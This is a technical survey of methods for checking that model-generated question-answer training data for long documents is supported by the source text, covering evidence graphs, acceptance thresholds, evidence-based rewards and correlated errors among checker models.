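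The outdated revenue figure can pass as well. If the whole answer is "Northern's revenue was $216 million", page 12 supports it and the note on page 41 contradicts it. But before building the graph, the analyzer discards passages that are relevant to the question but don't support the answer, so that they don't inflate breadth. The note is therefore lost even if the method reads every chunk, and the model approves the step from page 12 alone. This matters most for answers written from a chunk, because when *LongForge* makes its own data, the answering model sees the whole document and can find the note itself.

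### Seven public training sets

The team ran the analyzer on 1,000 random examples from each of seven public sets of long-document training data: LongAlign, LongAlpaca, LongReward, LongMIT, LongMagpie, SEALONG and LongFaith. The analyzer produced usable graphs for 6,834 of the 7,000 examples.

In these graphs, 23.3% of the reasoning steps were unsupported, and 43.8% of the examples had every step supported. If unsupported steps were spread evenly, a six-step answer would have about a 20% chance of being fully supported, so the failures must be concentrated in some of the examples. Average correctness ranged from 0.905 in LongAlign to 0.572 in LongAlpaca. More than half of the steps were unsupported in 39% of LongAlpaca's examples and 29% of LongMagpie's, compared with at most about a tenth in each of the other five sets.

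Longer chains of reasoning were somewhat more likely to contain an unsupported step. However, 43.4% of the examples had a depth of 1, meaning they had no chain. These included 486 that appeared to have at least three steps before the analyzer removed rewordings.

The answers were incomplete in 10.2% of the examples, and in 7.2% they covered nothing the question asked for. SEALONG had the most of these complete misses, at 19.2%. High completeness is easy to achieve in this data because 82.4% of the questions ask for only one thing.

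Two doctoral students checked 346 of the graphs by hand. The stricter one found no major error in the breadth score for 99.7% of them, in depth for 97.4%, in correctness for 89.6% and in completeness for 98.0%. On individual steps, human and model judgments agreed 92.8% of the time. The true share of unsupported steps would be about 16% if every disagreement was a false alarm by the model, and about 31% if every one was a missed error. The students worked from the stored graphs, so the audit is less informative about evidence that the model never extracted, which would make a sound step look unsupported.

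The 23.3% also leaves out isolated sentences, because they aren't steps. The total amount of unsupported text could therefore be higher.

Answers used only a little more evidence when documents were longer. The number of chunks containing evidence grew roughly as the document's length to the power of 0.15, so a document ten times as long had only about 1.4 times as many chunks with evidence. On average, 12.1% of a document's chunks contained evidence for the answer, and in LongMIT, which has the longest documents, only 2.5% did. The team calls this a defect. A model trained on this data gets little practice in combining information from across a long text, but this isn't a grounding error, because a question about one figure may need only one passage, however long the report is.

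### The gate on new data

*LongForge* also generates training data, with five question-answer pairs for each document. The analyzer then checks that each answer covers everything the question asks for (C = 1) and that its correctness reaches a threshold that depends on the number of steps.

| Reasoning steps | Lowest correctness allowed | Unsupported steps allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1.00 | 0 |
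| 3–5 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 6–7 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 8–11 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 12–15 | 0.75 | 3 |

The team relaxed the threshold because the judge makes occasional mistakes, and a longer chain gives it more chances to reject a good answer. They describe the rule as allowing one questionable step in a long chain, but it allows two once a chain reaches eight steps and three once it reaches twelve. The loosest threshold applies to the 94.1% of accepted answers that have at least six steps. Average correctness in the resulting training sets was about 0.92 to 0.93, so the analyzer still judged roughly one step in thirteen unsupported. Human and model judgments differed at a similar rate, so some of these steps may be fine.

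When an answer fails, the model receives a list of the unsupported statements and unanswered parts, then writes a new answer. For the example above, the list would include the missing share of group revenue and the claim that the plants caused the restatement. The model can try again up to three times. Of 20,480 answers, 87.5% passed on the first try, and 99.2% had passed once retries were included. Only 55.5% of the examples from the seven public sets would have passed the same check.

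The same DeepSeek model wrote and judged the new answers, whereas NVIDIA and Song et al. used a judge from a different model family to avoid shared mistakes. The human audit covered only the seven public sets, so nobody has checked whether the judge is more lenient towards its own model's answers. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that the judge will accept a bad answer, as with CuratorKIT's retries.

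Checking takes far more model calls than writing. Each accepted pair took about 137 calls, and fewer than two of them were for writing the question and answer. Three-quarters of all calls were for searching chunks for evidence. Most of these calls are short, but each must include the answer as well as the chunk, so the model processes a typical 520-token answer about 100 times. The number of calls grows in proportion to the document's length, so at four characters per token, a 128,000-token document would need more than 400 calls to search for evidence for a single answer.

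### Training results without a test of the gate

The team built two training sets from the accepted pairs. For LongForge-1, they selected one pair per document, favoring broader, deeper answers. For LongForge-N, they joined all the pairs about a document into one conversation, so each example uses about half of the document's chunks. They fine-tuned two models on 2,048 examples from each set and averaged the scores over six long-document benchmarks and three runs.

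| Training data | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| LongMagpie, the best of the public sets | 45.92 | 54.74 |
| LongForge-1 | 48.87 | 56.90 |
| LongForge-1 with breadth and depth lowered to the public sets' level | Not tested | 55.74 |
| LongForge-N | 50.63 | 57.87 |

Lowering breadth and depth reduced the score by 1.16 points. Both versions came from the same pool of accepted pairs, so this difference shows the effect of the mix of examples, not of the gate. The paper doesn't include a run on ungated data. In a comparison of that kind, the AllSpark Team's gap check added 1.42 points.

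On Qwen3.5-4B, the version with lower breadth and depth still beat LongMagpie by 1.00 point. The gate may have contributed, but so may the different documents, questions and answering model. Only one answer in eight failed the first check, so gated and ungated data would be mostly identical, and the gate's effect could well be small.

The public sets also don't show that better-supported reasoning leads to higher scores. LongMagpie had many examples with mostly unsupported steps but produced the best results of the seven. LongAlign had the highest correctness but scored 50.33 on Qwen3.5-4B, below the 51.57 for LongAlpaca, which had the lowest correctness. The sets differ in many other ways, and these benchmarks mostly score final answers, so they could miss harm from unsupported reasoning.

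### Rewarding the model for finding evidence

Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026), in *LongRLVR*, store the evidence with each question and use it during reinforcement learning. All three also worked on *LongPO*. They make the data as follows:

1. A program divides a document of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens into 64 chunks and groups chunks on similar subjects.
2. A model reads one group and writes questions, answers and a list of the chunks that each answer needs.
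3. The same model rates each result from 1 to 10 for clarity, correctness and the relevance of its evidence.
4. The developers keep the best result for each document if its rating is at least 9.

This produced about 46,000 examples. Grouping by subject has an advantage over cutting out consecutive pages, because page 12 and the note on page 41 are both about Northern's revenue and could end up in the same group. If they don't, the generator will write $216 million as before.

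A high rating doesn't rule out small errors. In the paper's example, from a novel about the end of American civilisation, the answer says the population fell from 90 million to 12 million, but the source says it fell to less than 12 million.

During training, the model reads the whole document, names the chunks it considers necessary and then answers. The reward for naming chunks is an F-score that gives more weight to recall than to precision:

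F₂ = 5PR / (4P + R).

Here P is the share of named chunks that are in the stored list, and R is the share of the stored list that the model named. Suppose the stored list contains pages 12 and 41. Naming only page 12 gives P = 1, R = 0.5 and F₂ = 0.56. Naming both, plus page 3, gives P = 0.67, R = 1 and F₂ = 0.91, so missing a necessary page lowers the score more than adding an unnecessary one. If the answer is right, the total reward is 1 + F₂. If it is wrong, the reward is 0.1 × F₂, which gives the model some credit for finding the evidence.

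Chen and colleagues argue that rewarding only the answer teaches a model little about finding evidence. When an answer needs several chunks, naming one of them may earn no reward unless the model also names the others. If four chunks are needed and the model names each with an independent probability of 20%, it names the other three only 0.8% of the time. The evidence reward gives credit for each needed chunk the model names, even if it misses the others.

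The table shows scores on LongBench v2.

| Model | Original | Answer reward only | Answer and evidence rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.4 | 32.4 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 32.4 | 38.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.2 | 39.8 | 46.5 |

The evidence reward added 3.8 to 6.7 points. *MAVEN* (Gao and Marttinen, 2026) used a similar reward with different training data and raised scores on the same test by only 1.0 to 1.3 points, so the size of the gain depends heavily on the setup.

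The 7-billion-parameter model also scored higher with better-rated examples: 38.6 with the best, 36.6 with middling ones and 34.8 with the worst. The rating combines clarity, correctness and evidence, so these scores don't isolate the effect of better grounding.

*LongRLVR* also drops questions that the model in training already answers well from the full document. A grounding check would treat a match between such an answer and the generated one as evidence for keeping the pair. Dropping these pairs leaves the hard questions, along with any whose generated answers are wrong. But removing the hard questions as well lowered the score from 38.6 to 35.8, so their value for training seems to have outweighed the harm from any errors among them.

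The evidence reward checks which chunks the model names, but not whether the reasoning uses them correctly. A model could name pages 12 and 41, give a made-up reason for the restatement and still receive the full reward for a correct final figure. The stored list may also include chunks that the answer hardly needs. Gao and Marttinen tested for this by measuring how much each chunk helped a separate model predict the stored answer. They dropped an example if one chunk provided more than 80% of the benefit of the whole list.

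Their own training method uses the same measurement as a reward. The model collects evidence before answering and earns a reward for dropping a passage if the stored answer then becomes easier to predict. This teaches it to ignore distractions when the stored answer is right. But if the stored answer is the outdated $216 million, the note on page 41 makes that answer less likely, so the model earns a reward for dropping the note. *LongRLVR* has a similar problem if its stored evidence is page 12 alone, because naming page 41 then lowers the model's precision. Developers should therefore check stored answers against the full document before using either reward.

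## Unsupported content that passes when answers agree

A question-answer pair passes the check when the answers from the chunk and the full document both match the generated answer. An unsupported answer can also pass, because the two runs share sources of error and are more likely to agree on such an answer than independent runs would be. The full document contains the chunk, so a misleading sentence in the chunk can affect both answers. The same model often produces both answers and can rely on the same memorized information each time. Both runs also receive the same question, which may contain a false assumption or reveal the answer.

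Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim, and it applies here too. Let p₁ be the probability that the chunk run reproduces an unsupported answer, p₂ the same probability for the full-document run, and ρ the correlation between the two events. The probability that both runs reproduce the answer is

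p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

If each run reproduces 10% of unsupported answers and the runs are independent (ρ = 0), 1% get past both. This rises to 5.5% with ρ = 0.5 and 10% with ρ = 1, where the second run catches nothing that the first missed.

There appears to be no published measurement of ρ for a chunk run and a full-document run, but repeated runs of one model give some idea of the problem. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed tests in which models answered each question 50 times. For every model and test set, agreement among the 50 answers was correlated with correctness, but only weakly. On GPQA, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions, there were 77% of cases in which at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. A model reading a report should make far fewer mistakes, because these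 were hard questions answered from memory, but repeating a run still can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

### Answers from memory

A fifth question about the invented annual report is "Which agency enforces the US food-labelling rules that the Northern division follows?" Page 12 mentions the rules but no agency. The generator answers "the Food and Drug Administration (FDA)" from memory. Both runs may do the same, even with a prompt that restricts them to the text. If they do, all three answers match, although the report never names the FDA.

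The answer might also be false. The FDA oversees labels on most packaged food in the United States, but the Department of Agriculture oversees those on meat and poultry, and the report doesn't describe what the division makes.

Adding the no-document answer exposes this case, but it doesn't help when every run misreads the text in the same way. In the table, the generator and both runs wrongly apply Northern's 8% growth to the whole group.

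| Question | Generated answer | Chunk answer | Full-document answer | No-document answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which agency enforces the US food-labelling rules that the division follows? | The FDA | The FDA | The FDA | The FDA |
| How much did group revenue grow? | 8% | 8% | 8% | Abstains |

The growth question looks like an ideal training example, because the model can answer it only with the report.

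If the question leaves out "US", a model without the report may abstain because it is unclear which country's rules are meant. The pair then appears to depend on the report, but the report supplies only the country, and the agency still comes from memory.

The report may still support an answer that the model also knows from memory. To check, the developer can ask the model to quote the supporting sentence and have a program confirm that the sentence is in the document. No sentence in the report names the FDA, so the model would have no sentence to quote in support of that answer. For the growth question, the quotation would be about the Northern division, so a judge model or a person could notice the mistake.

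Models can use memory when the supplied text doesn't help. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave models 300 claims from fact-checking organisations. In one test, they removed the relevant evidence and left only passages about other claims. The models should have declined to decide, but they reached a verdict on 7 to 14% of the claims. Some of these verdicts may have been correct, but the passages didn't support them.

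Judge models have the same weakness. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, had four large models list the unsupported statements in 1,405 summaries. The best reached an F1 of only 0.67. One main cause of error was that the models accepted true information missing from the source because it matched what they had learned in training. For example, one summary gave the first name of "Mr. Adams", the president of Sinn Féin, though the article never did.

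The models also made the opposite mistake, flagging details that a summary had left out even though the prompt told them to check only what the summary included. In a training filter, this mistake would cause good answers to be rejected for being short.

People also miss unsupported statements. Earlier annotators had marked 500 of the summaries as consistent with their sources. Peisakhovsky and colleagues had a model suggest possible errors, reviewed the suggestions themselves, and found real errors in 128 of these summaries.

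In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) show how often a generator adds facts of this kind. They had gpt-oss-120b write test questions and answers from textbook chunks of about 4,000 tokens, then reviewed 120 pairs by hand. They judged 111 correct but only 104 fully supported by the chunk. In physics, 19 of 20 were correct and 14 were supported.

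In most of the grounding failures, either the generator had added correct information that the chunk lacked, or the question referred to the text and made no sense without it. Such references matter less in training, as long as they are clear in the full document.

Their standard for support was strict. They marked an answer about the melting of salt as unsupported because the chunk lacked a standard thermodynamic equation, even though the equation appeared in the question. They also rejected an answer that called the protective layer on stainless steel "chromium oxide", partly because the textbook says only that the chromium corrodes and forms an oxide layer. That answer is true and arguably follows from the text. A developer has to decide how much background knowledge an answer may use, or two reviewers will label the same pair differently.

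### Errors inside the question

The comparison checks only the answers, so a question with an unsupported premise can pass. Suppose the generator asks, "By how much did the two new plants raise the Northern division's revenue?" and answers "8%". Page 12 of the report mentions the plants and the 8% growth but doesn't connect them. The model will probably answer "8%" from both the chunk and the full document. The no-document test doesn't catch the problem either, because a model can't guess the figure without the report. A model trained on this example then learns to accept a causal claim that the report doesn't support.

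Questions written from a faulty summary can inherit its errors. In an example from Peisakhovsky and colleagues, an article reports that Philips sold more than 250,000 units on Amazon, but the summary credits Amazon with record sales. The question "What did Amazon accomplish?" repeats the mistake. A model given the article may answer with the sales figure despite the wrong name.

Sometimes the whole question has no basis in the text. Majurski and Matuszek gave phi-4, a small Microsoft model, a passage about Queen Victoria's sheltered childhood. The model generated a question about how the British Empire's educational policies had shaped the leadership qualities needed in the 21st century. Two runs would probably answer with general remarks about education and leadership, and a judge could easily decide that the answers match.

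To catch a false premise, the developer can combine the question and answer into a statement and check each part of it. Here the parts are that the new plants raised Northern's revenue and that revenue rose 8%. The report supports only the 8% rise. The answering prompt can also offer a reply for questions that assume something the text doesn't support. Without it, the model is limited to accepting the premise or responding that the text has no answer, and neither is quite right.

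A question can also contain its own answer. If the generated question is "In which state did the division open its two Ohio plants?", every run will produce "Ohio". The no-document run exposes this case because the model can answer from the question alone.

Less obvious hints may have a similar effect. In Majurski and Matuszek's tests, GPT-4.1 mini wrote unusually long and detailed questions, and nearly every model they tested scored close to 100% on them. They suspect the extra detail made the questions easier, but didn't test this by shortening them.

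### Errors that survive rewording

Rewording the question is an easy way to make the runs less alike. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that repeatedly answered "no" to "Is 3691 a prime number?" and claimed that 7 and 13 divide it. Sampling more answers to that question would only have made the wrong answer look more certain, but the model correctly answered "yes" when asked whether only 1 and 3691 divide the number.

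Rewording works only for errors that depend on the wording. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) measured how many do by giving 16 models several versions of multiple-choice questions, with the options or examples reordered or the text paraphrased. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama 2 13B Chat gave different answers across versions for about 60% of the questions, while its overall accuracy hardly changed. On TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions, most errors stayed the same in every version.

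They then tested four common methods of detecting hallucinations, which mostly measure how uncertain a model is, on three sets of questions. The methods' average scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but between right and wrong answers in only 6, so these methods track consistency more than correctness.

The study used older models and simple detectors, and it tested facts about the world instead of faithfulness to a source. A grounding check has more information because it includes the document. But comparing two answers still tests consistency, so a misreading the model makes in both runs will pass.

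### Checking with a different model

If one model repeats its own mistakes, the natural response is to use a different model for the second run or, as NVIDIA did, as the judge.

There is good evidence that a second model helps detect wrong answers. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tried to detect wrong answers to general-knowledge questions by sampling several answers from a model and measuring how well they agreed. They then added agreement with a second model's answers. With Llama 3 70B as the second model, this raised AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, by 0.07 to 0.10 on average. Even a second model weaker than the first could improve detection.

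To save computation, Xue and colleagues also tested a version that calls the second model only when the first model's answers show a middling level of agreement. Calling it for 40 to 49% of questions gave 70% of the improvement. This rule is a poor fit for a developer worried about shared errors, because it accepts an answer without calling the second model when the first is very consistent, which is where persistent errors are.

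*C2-Faith* (2026), which tests whether judges can find errors planted in written reasoning, is also encouraging. Few of the errors went undetected by all three judges, and combining the judges could raise detection above 98%. But one judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, flagged 29.6% of the unaltered examples, so rejecting everything that any judge flags would lose many good pairs. Planted errors may also be easier to find than the ones a generator makes.

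Other measurements show that different models often make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

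Those models answered from memory. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested something closer to a grounding check: whether one short text follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The nine judges came from seven model families. They gave a unanimous label to 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those labels were wrong, so unanimous verdicts were 90.9% accurate. Kohli estimates how many independent votes k judges are worth, given their average error correlation ρ:

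k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.39, nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Kohli deliberately included many items on which human annotators disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" are debatable. The judges would probably do better on a plain revenue figure.

Pavlíček and colleagues gave models the relevant evidence in their main tests. In one procedure, models proposed quotations for or against a claim, and another model, the auditor, judged what each quotation established. Using an auditor from a different model family did not make the verdicts more accurate or more independent of a single judge's verdicts.

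Choosing a model from another company doesn't prevent shared errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small open models was only 0.07, but the small models were right only 66% of the time. A vote of six leading and five small models scored 91.5%, below the 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

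Gorbett and colleagues found the same trade-off when they compared 15 open models on true and false claims, reading each verdict from the model's internal activity. With one reading method, pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. This happens because part of the shared error in the formula, p₁p₂, depends only on how often each model is wrong, so a less accurate second model can cancel the benefit of greater independence.

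A developer should therefore choose the second model by how well it does on labelled pairs from similar documents, including some that the first model gets wrong, rather than by who made it.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no labels. The developer asks a model to judge a claim and its exact opposite separately, for example "the report names the agency" and "the report does not name the agency". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. After they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the check exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared, depending on the dataset. It can't expose an error when a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those answers are consistent.

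### The effect on 1,000 pairs

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 pairs, of which 200 are unsupported, and the check rejects 10% of the 800 supported ones. If 30% of the unsupported pairs pass, the developer keeps 720 supported pairs and 60 unsupported ones. If shared errors raise that pass rate to 60%, 120 unsupported pairs remain.

All these rates are invented. For comparison, *GauntletScore* (2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard on which the latest models from four leading developers hallucinated at rates from 6.5% to 19.2%, even though they had the source document. A rate of 20% is therefore slightly pessimistic for a current model.

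The last two rows of the table show what happens if a pair has to pass two models, each of which rejects 10% of good pairs and passes 30% of bad ones.

| Check | Good pairs kept | Unsupported pairs kept | Unsupported share of kept pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, 30% of bad pairs pass | 720 | 60 | 7.7% |
| One model, 60% of bad pairs pass | 720 | 120 | 14.3% |
| Two models with independent errors | 648 | 18 | 2.7% |
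| Two models with an error correlation of 0.5 | 684 | 39 | 5.4% |

At a pass rate of 60%, the check discards 80 good pairs and 80 bad ones. A second model is still worth using if its errors are correlated with the first model's, but it then removes 21 more bad pairs instead of 42.

The developer can't see any of this from the number of pairs that pass. With one model, 780 pairs pass in the better case and 840 in the worse one, so the worse filter might make the data look cleaner. Someone has to compare a random sample of the accepted pairs with the full documents. In a sample of 300, about 23 pairs would be unsupported in the better case and 43 in the worse one.

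### Errors in the source

Even a perfect grounding check can't find an error in the document itself. One of Majurski and Matuszek's physics questions is about a table that gives Germany's share of renewable electricity in 2020 as 2.4%. The generated answer is that reaching 65% by 2030 would take about a 27-fold increase. The reviewers marked it as correct and supported, but noted that the table leaves out some renewable sources, so the answer is correct only relative to the table. Germany's real share that year was above 40%. Many models could read the table correctly and all confirm the answer.

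Consistency, support and truth can therefore come apart, as these answers about the annual report show.

| Answer | All runs agree | The report supports it | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Northern division opened two plants | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The FDA enforces the rules that the division follows | Yes | No | Probably |
| Group revenue rose 8%, if every run misreads page 12 | Yes | No | Unknown |
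| Group revenue was $840 million, if the accountants made a mistake | Yes | Yes | No |
| Northern's revenue was $209 million, if the full-document run overlooks page 41 | No | Yes | Yes |

Whether a source error matters depends on what the trained model is for. If it will answer questions about a supplied report, $840 million is the right target because that figure appears in the report. The error becomes harmful if the model later states the figure as fact without being given the report. The developer can reduce this risk by writing the answer as "According to page 3, group revenue was $840 million", which is true even if the accountants were wrong. A developer who needs the figure to be correct has to compare it with another source, such as the company's later accounts.
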